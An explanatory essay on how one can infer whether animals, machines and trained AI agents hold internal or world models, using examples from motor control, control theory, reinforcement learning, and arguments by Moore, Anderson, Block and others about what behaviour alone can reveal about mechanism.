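# Inferring internal models from skilled behaviour, in animals and in AI systems

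## Controllers, policies, bodies and internal models

In the science of movement, an internal model is something inside an animal or a machine that represents part of the world and predicts what that part will do. *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* credits the psychologist Kenneth Craik with proposing that the brain builds a replica of its surroundings from the senses and uses it to act on what is about to happen. Since then, researchers have often inferred that an animal, or lately an AI system, must be predicting because it does something difficult and well timed. But a system can also act skilfully because it has a good rule for what to do in each situation, or a body with the right mechanics.

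### Three ways to catch a ball

Take a fielder running to catch a ball that a batter has hit high into the air.

One kind of system estimates the ball's position and velocity, predicts where it will land, and runs there. Without air, the calculation is simple. A ball that leaves the ground with upward speed v and forward speed w stays up for T = 2v/g seconds, where g is 9.81 m/s², and lands w × T away. At 15 m/s up and 10 m/s forward, it stays up for about three seconds and lands about 31 metres away. Air changes the flight, and Höfer, Raisch and colleagues (2018), in *No free lunch in ball catching*, point out that predictions from a real ball's initial position and velocity alone are largely inaccurate, so a predictor must either include the air in its model or keep revising its answer during the flight.

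A rule-follower uses a rule that links what the fielder sees to how the fielder runs, and never computes a landing point. For instance, the fielder might back away while the ball's image rises faster and faster, and run in when the rise slows. Movement scientists call this online control because current sensory information steers the movement throughout. The rule needs only an angle that a camera image supplies directly, whereas the predictor needs the ball's distance, which Höfer and colleagues note is hard to estimate with a single eye or camera.

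The remaining system is a hypothetical robot hand built like a mousetrap. A latch holds the fingers open until a ball strikes the palm and releases it, and springs then close the fingers round the ball. The hand closes at the right time without computing when to do so, because the ball triggers it. Some theories of animal movement give the body a similar role. *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception* (Márquez and Treviño, 2026), a review of how people meet moving targets, describes the equilibrium-point hypothesis, according to which the nervous system specifies a desired posture and the limb's springiness and viscosity carry it there, with no explicit computation of forces. The review also describes how tensing opposed muscles together stiffens a limb and steadies it against disturbance, but uses more energy.

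The sprung hand handles only the last instant of the catch, so something else has to get it to the ball. This is a reason not to treat the three mechanisms as mutually exclusive. A fielder might predict roughly where to go, follow a rule on the way, and rely on compliant fingers at the end.

### Plants, controllers and the two kinds of internal model

Control engineers divide such systems into a controller and a plant, which is the thing being controlled. For a driver, the plant is the car; for the fielder, it is the fielder's own body, which turns muscle tensions into movement. The ball is not part of the plant, since nothing the fielder does alters its flight before contact. This distinction matters when someone attributes "a model" to a catcher, because a catcher could have a good model of their own legs without a good model of a ball in flight, or the reverse.

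The controller is whatever turns goals and sensory signals into commands to the plant, as the driver does for the car. It can work by feedback, measuring the result and correcting the error. For example, cruise control compares the car's speed with the set speed and adjusts the throttle, without needing information about the wind or the slope. A controller can also work by feedforward, issuing a command before there is any error to correct, as when a driver sees a hill coming and presses the accelerator early. Most skilled movement probably uses both.

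A policy is a mapping from situations to actions, such as "stop at red, go at green". *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* uses "controller" and "policy" for the same thing, as is common, but it is worth distinguishing the mapping (the policy) from the machinery that produces it (the controller). In this sense the predictor has a policy too, because each view of the ball leads to a definite step, but it need not store that policy. OpenAI's *Kinds of RL Algorithms*, a guide to reinforcement learning, describes methods that choose actions by planning and never explicitly represent a policy. The rule-follower differs from the predictor in that its policy already exists when the ball goes up.

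Motor scientists distinguish two kinds of internal model, which *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* defines by their direction. A forward model runs in the same direction as the plant, predicting the movement or sensations that will result from a motor command. An inverse model runs in the opposite direction, from a desired movement to the command that would produce it. In an example from *The Functional Role of the Periphery in Emotional Language Comprehension*, a forward model predicts that a full cup will feel heavy before the hand lifts it, and an inverse model supplies the commands that will bring it to the lips.

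If the plant turns a command u into a movement y = P(u), a forward model approximates P and an inverse model approximates P run backwards. Feeding a desired movement through a perfect inverse model and then through the plant produces that same movement, so an inverse model can serve as a feedforward controller by itself. A forward model only predicts the consequence of a command, so something else must choose the command. Noise aside, a given command to a body in a given state has one outcome, but many combinations of muscle and joint activity can bring the hand to the same place, so an inverse model has to select one of them.

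### Why delay made prediction attractive

A controller that relies on feedback can overcorrect when the feedback is delayed. Someone adjusting an unfamiliar shower feels water that left the mixer a few seconds ago, so they keep turning towards hot after the mixer is already hot enough, then turn back too far.

Nerves cause the same problem on a shorter timescale. According to *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model*, a visual signal takes about 30 milliseconds to reach the primary visual cortex and about 80 to reach the parietal cortex. The paper also gives nerve conduction delays in locomotor reflexes of about 10 milliseconds in a shrew and 100 in an elephant. Márquez and Treviño give 25–60 milliseconds before the felt position of a limb can influence its movement, 90–130 before a visually guided correction of the arm appears, and 150–250 for the full loop from eye to movement.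 A ball travelling at 20 m/s covers three to five metres during that full loop.

*Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* describes how delayed feedback affects a reaching hand under pure feedback control. When the hand reaches the target, the incoming signals still show it short of the target, so the controller keeps pushing and the hand overshoots. The controller then pulls the hand back but again reacts late, so the hand passes the target in the other direction.

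A little trigonometry shows how bad this can get. Suppose the hand swings about the target twice a second (2 Hz) and feedback arrives a tenth of a second late. Each cycle lasts half a second, so the feedback lags by a fifth of a cycle: 0.1 × 2 × 360° = 72°. Write the hand's displacement as sin ωt, where ω sets the speed of the swing, and let the controller push back in proportion to the displacement it last received, with strength k. The push is then

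−k sin(ωt − 72°) = −0.31k sin ωt + 0.95k cos ωt.

The sine term opposes the displacement, as a correction should, but at less than a third of the intended strength. The cosine term has the same sign as the hand's velocity at every moment. It pushes the hand the way it is already going, and so feeds the swing that the controller is there to stop. With the same delay a slow swing of half a cycle per second lags by only 18°, which is much easier to live with. At 5 Hz the lag is 180° and the correction points exactly the wrong way. (Friction and the viscosity of muscle take energy out of the swing, so a real limb can stay steady where this bare sum has it oscillating.)

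A forward model can compensate for the delay. The latest sensory signal gives the hand's position a tenth of a second ago. On this theory, the nervous system also has a copy of the commands it has sent since then, which physiologists call an efference copy. The forward model combines the old position with the newer commands to estimate where the hand is now, and the controller bases its corrections on that estimate instead of the old position. When the sensory signal for the present moment arrives, the nervous system uses any mismatch with the prediction to correct the next estimate. Márquez and Treviño trace the standard version of this account to work by Daniel Wolpert and colleagues in 1995.

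Delay gives a strong motive for prediction, but it may not make a forward model necessary. An animal can move more slowly, as large animals with long nerves do, or let stiff muscles absorb part of a disturbance before any signal returns. Bingham (2021), in *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, rejects the claim that a forward model is necessary. He presents models in which reaching is guided by information about time instead of distance and stays stable despite neural delay, without a forward model.

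### Model-based and model-free choice

Reinforcement learning, the study in AI and psychology of how systems learn from reward and punishment, makes a related distinction. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) lists four components: the states an agent can be in, the actions available in each state, the transitions between states that those actions cause, and the utilities, meaning how good or bad each state is for the agent at the time. A policy specifies an action for every state, and the task is to find a policy that earns the most utility over the long run.

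Consider a maze of four places: an entrance, a junction, a left arm with water and a right arm with a little food. To a thirsty rat, the water is worth 10 and the food 2.

A model-based rat holds a transition table of the maze (forward from the entrance leads to the junction, left from the junction leads to the left arm, right leads to the right arm) and a separate record of what is in each arm. At the entrance it looks ahead through the branches, finds a value of 10 at the end of one and 2 at the end of the other, and heads for the water. A maze with ten two-exit junctions in a row has 1,024 routes, and Dolan and Dayan stress how quickly such a search exceeds working memory.

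A model-free rat has no table of what leads where. It has one number for each action in each place, an estimate of the total reward that will follow, and it takes the action with the highest number. Experience sets the numbers through a prediction error:

error = reward received + value of the next place − value stored for the action just taken,

where the value of a place is the highest number stored there. After each step the rat adds some fraction of the error, say half, to the stored number. Start everything at zero and let the rat happen to go left every time. On the first run the water raises "left at the junction" from 0 to 5, while "forward at the entrance" stays at 0 because the junction was still worth nothing when the rat reached it. On the second run the two numbers become 7.5 and 2.5, and on the third 8.75 and 5. The value of the water seeps back towards the entrance, and after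 enough runs the rat heads for it without hesitation. Yet nowhere does the rat hold the information that turning left leads to the left arm, or that the left arm contains water.

Both rats end up making the same turns in this maze, but they differ in flexibility and in how much computation they need. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* compares the model-free store to a look-up table, which takes little computation to consult but is slow to change because only new experience can alter its entries. A model-based system needs more computation because it searches each time it chooses, but it can revise its choice as soon as its information about the maze or the rewards changes.

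The dispute behind this distinction is older than reinforcement learning. Dolan and Dayan recount that stimulus-response psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century compared learning to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing responses, while Edward Tolman held that a rat in a maze forms "a field map of the environment".

Motor science and reinforcement learning use similar terms in slightly different ways. An animal might use a forward model only to estimate where its hand is now, then apply a stored policy to that estimate. In motor science terms, the animal would have an internal model, but in reinforcement learning terms its choice of action would still be model-free, because it didn't compare predicted outcomes.

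### What an observer would need to see

*Embodied Heuristics* quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins on a player catching a high ball: "He behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations". This is true of a player who predicts where the ball will land, and equally true of one who follows a rule and arrives at the same spot at the same time. "Model" can mean a separable part that the system runs, information spread through a controller, or only a convenience in the observer's description, and Dawkins's remark is compatible with all three. Watching more catches may not settle the question, because the competing accounts of catching often predict similar running paths, as Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) write in *The predictive outfielder*.

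Preferring one account to the others requires at least an observation about which they make different predictions. If the ball vanishes halfway through its flight, a predictor can still run to where it expects the ball to land, a pure rule-follower has lost its input, and the sprung hand is unaffected until the ball touches it. If gravity changes, a predictor with the old value in its model should err in a direction that an observer can calculate beforehand. Neither test is conclusive, because a rule-follower might hold its last speed when the ball disappears, and a predictor might revise its value for gravity within a few throws.

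Trained AI agents raise the same question. Márquez and Treviño describe a neural network that controls legged robots as they walk over rough ground, get up after falls and kick a ball. The network learned by trial and error over millions of simulated episodes, guided only by reward, while its trainers randomised masses, friction and delays. Its training was "model-free", meaning that nobody gave it a forward or inverse model, but it could still have learned one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cite mounting evidence that model-free agents may learn world models implicitly. They define a world model as a predictor of the environment's next state given its present state and an action, so a representation of the present state alone does not count. They contrast the possibility of implicit world models with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that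 the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can do without internal representations of it.

The answer matters in practice. Richens and colleagues note that access to an agent's world model would help people predict its behaviour where safety is at stake and apply formal planning methods to it. If an agent has only a stored policy, an engineer can still query the policy or test it in simulation, but the agent has no internal model of what its actions will lead to.

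## What "internal model" can mean

The term "internal model" has a weak sense, a strong sense and one in between, so scientists can agree about every measurement of a skilled movement and still disagree about whether an internal model produced it.

In the weak sense, an internal model is an as-if model, which belongs to the scientist's description. The claim is only that equations containing a prediction describe behaviour accurately. The evidence for it is a good fit, preferably in conditions that were not used to choose the equations. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) recounts an experiment by Wolpert and colleagues that supplies such evidence. People moved one arm in the dark, sometimes with a machine helping or resisting, and then reported where the arm was. Their errors fitted an estimator that combines a forward model with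 the felt position of the arm, but not one that uses felt position alone. This is good evidence that people behave as if they had a forward model, but it does not show that some part of the brain corresponds to the forward model in the equations.

An implicit model is information about the plant or the world that can be recovered from a controller, although no separable part of the controller holds it. To claim that a controller has one, an analyst needs a rule that turns quantities inside the controller into facts about the world, and that keeps working when those facts change. The analyst also needs some assurance that the information came from the controller and not from the rule, because someone who knows enough physics can write a rule that gives the correct strength of gravity even when the controller holds no information about it.

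An explicit model is a separable part of a system that the system can run or query, even on commands it has not issued, and can reuse for new tasks. Evidence for such a model has to come at least partly from inside the system. Ideally, an experimenter finds the part, alters it, and shows that behaviour in several tasks changes as the model's altered predictions imply.

These definitions are easier to apply to machines whose workings nobody disputes.

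### An integrator on a hill

Take cruise control again. Let y be the difference between the car's speed and the set speed, u the extra throttle, and d the effect of a steady slope. In simplified units,

dy/dt = −y + u + d.

The −y term is drag, which pulls the difference back towards zero. A proportional controller sets u = −Ky, so its push grows with the error. The speed settles when dy/dt = 0, which gives y = d/(1 + K). On a hill that would slow the car by 10 km/h without control, K = 4 leaves it 2 km/h slow and K = 99 leaves it 0.1 km/h slow. The error never reaches zero, because without an error there would be no push. Raising K shrinks the error, but a high K causes overshoot when feedback is delayed.

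An integral controller keeps a running total z of the error y, so that dz/dt = y, and sets u = −kz. The total stops changing only when y = 0, so the car can settle only at exactly the set speed. At that point u = −d, and the throttle cancels the effect of the hill. The controller does not need to be given the slope of the hill or the car's drag.

Francis and Wonham generalised this result in the mid-1970s as the internal model principle. In words that Bin and colleagues quote, a controller that removes the error completely, and goes on doing so when the plant's parameters vary, must contain "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals". Exogenous signals are those that come from outside, such as the slope. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, puts it informally: a good controller contains a model of whatever generates the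 signals it has to track. (Cybernetics has an older slogan to similar effect, that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates.)

A constant slope satisfies the equation dw/dt = 0. Once the error has gone, the integrator satisfies the same equation, dz/dt = 0, and this is all that "copy" means here. A slope that rises and falls as a sine wave of frequency ω satisfies a different pair of equations, dw₁/dt = w₂ and dw₂/dt = −ω²w₁, and to cancel it the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency. An integrator can make the swings in speed worse on such a road, because its correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. With k = 1 and ω = 1, the car's speed swings by the full amplitude of d, whereas with no controller it would swing by 71% of that.

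The principle also needs conditions to rule out trivial cases. Bin and colleagues point out that a system whose output never responds to the disturbance regulates perfectly and contains no model of it. Francis and Wonham exclude this case by requiring that regulation survive changes to the plant. That condition suits engineering better than biology, where it is often hard to say which part of a cell is the plant and which is the controller. Eduardo Sontag's *Adaptation and regulation with signal detection implies internal model* instead requires the output to react to sudden changes in the input, and adds some technical assumptions. A system that meets these conditions must contain the internal model, though the model may appear only after a change of variables.

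A circuit that experimenters have built in *E. coli* bacteria shows what that qualification can involve. One molecule, x₁, forms at a fixed rate y₀. Another, x₂, forms at a rate equal to the regulated output y. The two bind and destroy each other at a rate ηx₁x₂, so

dx₁/dt = y₀ − ηx₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = y − ηx₁x₂.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = y₀ − y. The difference between the two concentrations integrates the error, but neither molecule does so alone, so a biologist who searched the cell for a single integrating molecule would not find one.

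Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, ask what kind of model the principle delivers. For systems without inputs, their definition is that M models X if there is a map μ from the states of X onto the states of M such that

μ(next state of X) = next state of M, starting from μ(present state of X).

This is a weak requirement. Suppose a traffic signal steps through four phases, and a lamp switches on or off at each step. If μ maps phases one and three to "on" and phases two and four to "off", the lamp counts as a model of the signal, even if no wire connects them. Baltieri and colleagues say that such a map exists outside the two systems, in the analyst's description, unlike an internal model that is an actual mechanism. They also doubt some of the principle's assumptions. One is that the controller stops depending on its input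 once the target is reached, which fails when noise keeps disturbing the plant. Another, which they find hard to motivate, is that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

The cruise controller has a little more of an internal model than the lamp does. Since z settles at d/k, anyone who knows k can recover any slope from z. This makes the integrator an implicit model of the disturbance, but a limited one. If the engine loses half its power, z doubles on the same hill, and the same calculation gives twice the true slope. Strictly, z stores the throttle correction needed for the hill. The integrator is also not a forward model of the car, because it can't take a throttle setting and return the resulting speed.

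### Watt's governor

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine running at a nearly steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens wider.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made this machine famous in cognitive science in 1995. Bechtel's *Dynamics and Decomposition* describes how van Gelder compared it with an imaginary computational governor that does the same job. He argued that Watt's machine represents nothing and, in the psychologist Tonneau's summary, suggested that cognition is more like such a system than a digital computer. Van Gelder accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so lets a system behave appropriately towards it. But he held that describing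 a system in terms of representations must also help to explain it, and he observed that standard explanations of Watt's governor never mention representations.

Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the absence of the word "representation" proves little. Steam pressure drives the flywheel, centrifugal force sets the angle of the arms, and a mechanical linkage sets the valve. But we understand why the machine works only when we see that the angle stands in for the flywheel's speed and that the valve uses it that way. Bechtel's account of representation therefore has three terms, which here are the angle, the speed it carries information about, and the valve that uses the information.

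He is right that the angle of the arms carries information about the engine's speed. When the engine runs steadily, the arms settle at an angle φ from the vertical given by cos φ = g/(lΩ²), where g is gravitational acceleration, l is the length of the arms and Ω is the speed of the spindle. With arms 30 cm long, the angle is about 48° at 7 radians per second and 59° at 8. Most theorists also require that a representation be able to misrepresent, and the governor meets this requirement. If the drive to the spindle slips, the arms sink as they would for a slow engine, and the valve opens even though the engine is running fast.

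Bechtel has the stronger argument, but it shows only that the angle of the arms represents the engine's present speed. The governor has no forward model, because nothing in it takes a valve setting and predicts the resulting speed. It also lacks the kind of model that Francis and Wonham meant. A heavier load needs a wider valve opening, but the valve opens wider only if the arms hang lower, which happens only if the engine runs slower. The governor therefore leaves a lasting error under a constant load, just as the proportional cruise controller does on a hill.

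### A simulation inside the controller

The Smith predictor, which Bin and colleagues trace to a 1958 book by O. J. M. Smith, is a controller for plants with a delay. Suppose that hot water takes three seconds to travel from a mixer to a shower head, where a sensor measures its temperature. A Smith predictor contains a simulation of the mixer, which gives the temperature ŷ(t) of the water leaving it now, and a simulated three-second pipe, which gives ŷ(t − 3), the temperature that the sensor should be measuring. The controller acts on

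ŷ(t) + [measured temperature − ŷ(t − 3)].

If the simulation is accurate, the bracket is zero and the controller adjusts the mixer as though there were no pipe. If the hot supply cools enough to make the mixed water two degrees colder than the simulation predicts, the bracket falls to −2 three seconds later and the controller compensates.

This is an explicit model. An engineer can disconnect the simulation, run it on an untried mixer setting, or use it to design a different controller. It also causes distinctive errors. If the real pipe is replaced with one that takes four seconds and the simulated pipe stays at three, the simulated hot water arrives a second before the real hot water whenever the controller turns up the heat. For that second the bracket is negative, and the controller adds unnecessary heat.

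Bin and colleagues argue that the internal model principle does not cover forward models like this one, because a forward model takes copies of the commands as input, whereas an integrator takes the error. "Internal model" can therefore mean a copy of whatever generates the disturbance or a simulation of the controller's own plant, and a controller may have either without the other.

Whether a model is explicit depends on how the machine is built. An engineer can use algebra to merge the Smith predictor's simulation and control rule into one formula that produces exactly the same commands. A device that computes the merged formula has no separate simulation to disconnect.

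### A table of correct responses

A table could replace the shower's controller by listing the correct mixer setting for every combination of measured temperature and recent settings. If its size were no obstacle, it would run the shower just as well, yet no entry gives the temperature that a setting will produce. Someone who knew that the table was for a 38° shower might work out the length of the delay from the entries, so the table holds some implicit information about the plant, though most of the reasoning would be the analyst's. If the bather wants 35° instead, the table has no entries for that goal, while the Smith predictor needs only a new set point.

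The trouble is not that a table is too crude to be a model. The model-based rat of the previous section had a table too, but its entries gave the place that each action leads to. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, offers a way to state the difference. Given a history h, the joint probability of an action a and the next observation o′ is

p(a, o′ | h) = p(a | h) × p(o′ | h, a).

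The policy is p(a | h), and the forward model is p(o′ | h, a). An inverse model is p(a | h, o′), the probability of the action given the outcome. One can specify the policy without specifying the forward model, as a table of responses does.

### Usage in motor science

When motor scientists say that an animal has an internal model, they usually mean more than that it behaves as if it had one. McNamee and Wolpert, in *Internal Models in Biological Control*, describe internal models of both the motor system and the environment's dynamics, and review evidence that the brain implements them. Huang, Isidori and colleagues (2019), in *Internal models in control, biology and neuroscience*, start from the control engineers' principle and extend the discussion to other fields that use the term. Even "forward model" is ambiguous. Karniel (2002), in *Three creatures named 'forward model'*, identified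 three things that share the name.

Bin and colleagues say we don't yet know how far the nervous system represents internal models explicitly, or whether different kinds of model, and feedback control, have separate neural substrates. Brooks and colleagues found neurons deep in the cerebellum of monkeys that responded when a motor turned the monkey's head but not when the monkey turned it. When the motor added the same extra turn to every voluntary movement, the response to the extra turn gradually faded to nothing, as it should if a forward model had learned to predict it. This is much more direct evidence of an explicit model than a fit to behaviour, because the experimenters recorded what looks like a prediction error and watched it shrink with learning. However, Bin and colleagues caution that those neurons may only receive the result of a prediction made elsewhere, or by several regions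 together.

An animal that uses copies of its motor commands does not necessarily have a forward model. Singing crickets use such copies to adjust their response to sound, but they could do this with a much simpler mechanism, such as turning down their hearing whenever they sing.

### Two meanings of "world model" in AI

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) separates two overlapping uses of "world model". Some researchers mean a representation of the present scene, including which objects are there, how they relate, and what state the hidden parts are in. Others mean a predictor that generates possible futures of the scene. In the notation of reinforcement learning, the first estimates the present state s from past observations, and the second predicts the next state s′ from s and an action a.

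A system can have one without the other. A cleaning robot's network might encode which room the robot is in but not where each door leads. Conversely, the Shanghai team notes that a video generator can produce realistic futures and still be an unreliable simulator for control, because it loses track of hidden state or gets the effects of interventions wrong. The team thinks understanding should come first and prediction should serve it, although its formal definition, a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions, is about change.

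Zhu's definition is broader, covering any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. Zhu adds that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. The angle of the arms on Watt's governor fails Zhu's definition only because the governor did not learn it. Richens and colleagues' definition is much stricter, since it requires a prediction of the next state given an action.

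Zhu distinguishes models that learn regularities by passive observation from models that predict how the environment responds to an agent's actions. A passive model might learn from street videos that rain tends to follow people opening umbrellas, and its predictions would be right most of the time. But an agent that used this model to choose its actions might open an umbrella to make it rain.

### Which sense a forecast needs

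People who say that a system has an internal model often want to predict what it will do in untested conditions. An as-if model supports such a prediction only if we also assume that it will continue to fit the system's behaviour, and the fit so far is not, on its own, a reason to assume that.

An implicit model can do better within a definite range. An engineer can predict from the integrator's equation that the car will hold its speed on a steady hill steeper than any it has climbed, if the engine is strong enough, and that it will hold its speed poorly on a rolling road. But the equation doesn't help if the driver wants to minimize fuel use instead of keeping a steady speed, because nothing in the controller relates throttle to fuel.

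A forecast about a new kind of goal is better supported if the system has an explicit model that covers the relevant states and actions, and uses that model to choose its actions. A system can have a model without using it this way. An animal can use a forward model only to locate its hand, and an AI agent's network might predict the results of actions without those predictions affecting what the agent does. To forecast that an agent will avoid a harmful side effect it has never encountered, one would need evidence that it predicts the side effect, that the prediction affects its choice of action, and that it prefers to avoid the harm.

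## Why behaviour alone does not fix the mechanism

A computer can sort a list of names alphabetically with quicksort, which splits the list around one name and then sorts each part, or with bubble sort, which runs through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Both produce the same list. *Behavior versus structure*, a short note on the theory of agents, uses sorting to illustrate that infinitely many algorithms compute any given computable function. Several formal arguments make this more precise and indicate what an observer would have to add to a record of behaviour to learn more about the mechanism.

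### Moore's sealed machines

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore published *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, a paper on what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. Each of Moore's machines has a finite number of states. Its current state determines its output, and its current state and next input together determine its next state.

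A box with a button that switches a lamp on and off needs only two internal states. But it could also contain a four-position wheel that moves one step with each press and lights the lamp at positions two and four. These two machines are equivalent, meaning that no sequence of presses, however long, will make their outputs differ. Moore showed that each family of equivalent machines has a smallest member, which is unique apart from the names of its states. At best, an experimenter who sees only the behaviour can find this smallest machine. It gives the least memory the behaviour requires, but the real machine may have more states.

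A finite experiment may not even establish how a machine will behave later. One box might switch a lamp on or off every time a button is pressed, while another contains a counter that lets the lamp switch a thousand times and then leaves it dark. An experimenter who stopped after a thousand presses could not tell them apart. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently later.

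The solution is to limit the number of states. If the box is known to have at most ten, eighteen presses are enough to predict all the lamp's later responses, because if two one-button machines of n states ever respond differently, they do so within 2n − 2 presses. Machines with several buttons are harder to identify, since one press might make untested states permanently unreachable. Moore therefore also considered experiments on several identical copies, and proved his main results for machines in which some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other.

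### A different format with different processes

Psychologists met a version of this problem when they argued about mental imagery in the 1970s. Some thought the mind stores images in a picture-like format, while others thought it stores propositions, which are abstract statements about what is where. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural data could not decide between the two views.

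Anderson's proof splits a theory of the mind into three operations. E encodes a stimulus S, T transforms the resulting representation, and D turns the outcome into a response, so the response is D(T(E(S))). Now suppose that a function f translates every representation into a different format without losing any distinctions, so that f⁻¹ translates it back. Build a second theory from the operations E\* = fE, T\* = fTf⁻¹ and D\* = Df⁻¹. Then

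D\*T\*E\* = (Df⁻¹)(fTf⁻¹)(fE) = DTE,

because each f⁻¹ undoes the f next to it. The two theories predict the same response to every stimulus.

He applies this to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the mind holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty cells, turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In the propositional theory, the mind holds a list of the letter's line segments, their lengths and angles, and the direction of the letter's axis. Each small turn of the grid corresponds to a small change in the directions on the list. Both theories need more steps when the letter is further from upright, so response times that rise with tilt would fit either.

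The proof requires the generous assumption that the T\* its formula guarantees can translate the list into a grid, turn the grid and translate it back, all in the time the original theory needs for the turn alone. T\* is also an odd rival to the picture theory, since a mind that converts its list into a picture in order to rotate it is using pictures. Anderson replies that the formula proves only that some T\* exists, and that a simpler one can usually be found in practice. He also allows that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice, and that physiological data might settle it.

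Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He alleged several fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function links the states of rival theories. This objection is fair for many pairs of theories. If the mind stores only a letter's name in one theory and its exact shape in another, no function can recover the shape from the name, and the theories predict different errors. Hayes-Roth also denied that propositional theories deserve equal credit merely because they can account for the data that support images. Anderson's answer was that researchers often only "intuit" that a representation implies a result, and that a successful prediction supports a representation only in combination with its processes.

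Anderson's argument weakens claims about pictures more than claims about prediction. If T is a forward model of the hand, then its mimic T\* is also a forward model and makes the same prediction in another code. The argument leaves the format of the model open, but both versions predict. A stored table of responses, like the one for the shower, is a more serious rival because it can omit the prediction altogether.

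### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined such a table for conversation. His machine must pass for a person in an hour of typed exchanges, as in Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. Its programmers list every string of sentences that two parties could type in an hour, and keep the strings in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps those Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine does the same with the strings that begin with A, B and C, typing the fourth sentence, and so on.

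Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit it shows belongs to its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is using it to refute a claim about the concept of intelligence. This is his reply to the objection that nobody could build it. He cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposes for the sake of argument that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences an hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for a single hour, more than the number of particles in the universe. Amending the claim so that intelligence must avoid such an explosion would concede Block's point, because it would put a condition on internal processing.

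Both replies work for a claim about concepts. But a biologist wants to know which mechanism is at work in a particular brain, and the table's size, 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, is an excellent reason to dismiss it.

### A planner and a table copied from it

Small tables are harder to dismiss. Suppose a maze has four rooms, A, B, C and D, joined by the passages A–B, B–D, A–C and C–D, with a charging point in D. One robot is a planner. It holds the list of passages and searches it for the shortest route to D, choosing the alphabetically earlier room if two routes are equally short. An experimenter writes down what it does in each room:

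A → B, B → D, C → D.

Suppose one robot plans its steps by searching for a route, while a second looks them up in a table that lists the planner's step from each room. The two robots take the same steps whichever room they start from. If the second robot also pauses in each room for as long as the planner spends searching, timing won't distinguish them either.

Then the experimenter closes the door between B and D. Both robots go from A to B and run into it. The planner deletes B–D from its list, searches again, and reaches D through A and C. The other robot's table still has D as the entry for B, so it keeps pushing at the door.

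This rules out that table, but a larger one could pass the same test. Four passages, each open or closed, make 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so a table with an entry for each of the three starting rooms under each combination needs 48 entries. A robot with this table and a record of which doors it had found closed would match the planner after any closure. But the planner needs only a list of the four passages, and the table grows much faster than that list as passages are added. With 20 passages, the planner needs a list of 20, while the table needs over a million entries per starting room.

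### Ruling out a table by its size

Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), a web forum post, bases a test on this difference in size. Suppose a box takes in bit strings, returns other strings, and appears to compute some function. A program that really computes the function has a fixed length however many inputs it handles, while a lookup table must grow with the number of cases it gets right.

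Harwood counts a program as a table if it stores a representation of each input and output and searches them for a match. If there are a hundred inputs and a hundred outputs, each a billion bits long, the simplest table would take up 200 billion bits. But a table could store short codes and use a separate routine to translate them, so any bound on a table's size has to allow for the best possible codes.

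Let the table have m cells, half for inputs and half for outputs. Say that string i fills nᵢ of the cells and has a code of lᵢ bits, so that the whole table takes L = Σ nᵢlᵢ bits. The codes can't all be very short, because the program has to be able to tell where one ends and the next begins. A result called the Kraft–McMillan inequality expresses this limit as Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1. Minimising L under that constraint gives lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ), which assigns the shortest codes to the commonest strings, and the smallest possible table has

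L_min = Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) bits.

If no string appears twice, this is m log₂ m. The routines for translating and searching would add more. So a program that is shorter than L_min and gets all the tested cases right is not a table of those cases.

Suppose a program of a million bits seems to add a thousand zeros to whatever string it receives. The quantity m log₂ m reaches a million when m is about 63,000, and half that many correct answers, about 31,500, rule out a lookup table. For a neural network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each, the same calculation gives roughly 275 million correct answers.

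One reader who commented on the post pointed out that a table could hash each input to get an address in the table, and suggested that the number of different outputs gives a more robust bound. Harwood agreed. If the table stores only outputs, the million-bit program has to pass about 63,000 tests. But a rat that can only turn left or right has two different outputs, so counting them would prove almost nothing.

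Programs can also mix calculation with lookup. To compute the square of x's last digit, a program might find the digit by calculation and then look up its square in a table of ten entries. Harwood says that this program does compute the function, since it has a fixed length and works for every x. A commenter replied that almost all real programs are such mixtures, and that for predicting what a box will do, which algorithm it uses matters much more than whether it uses a table.

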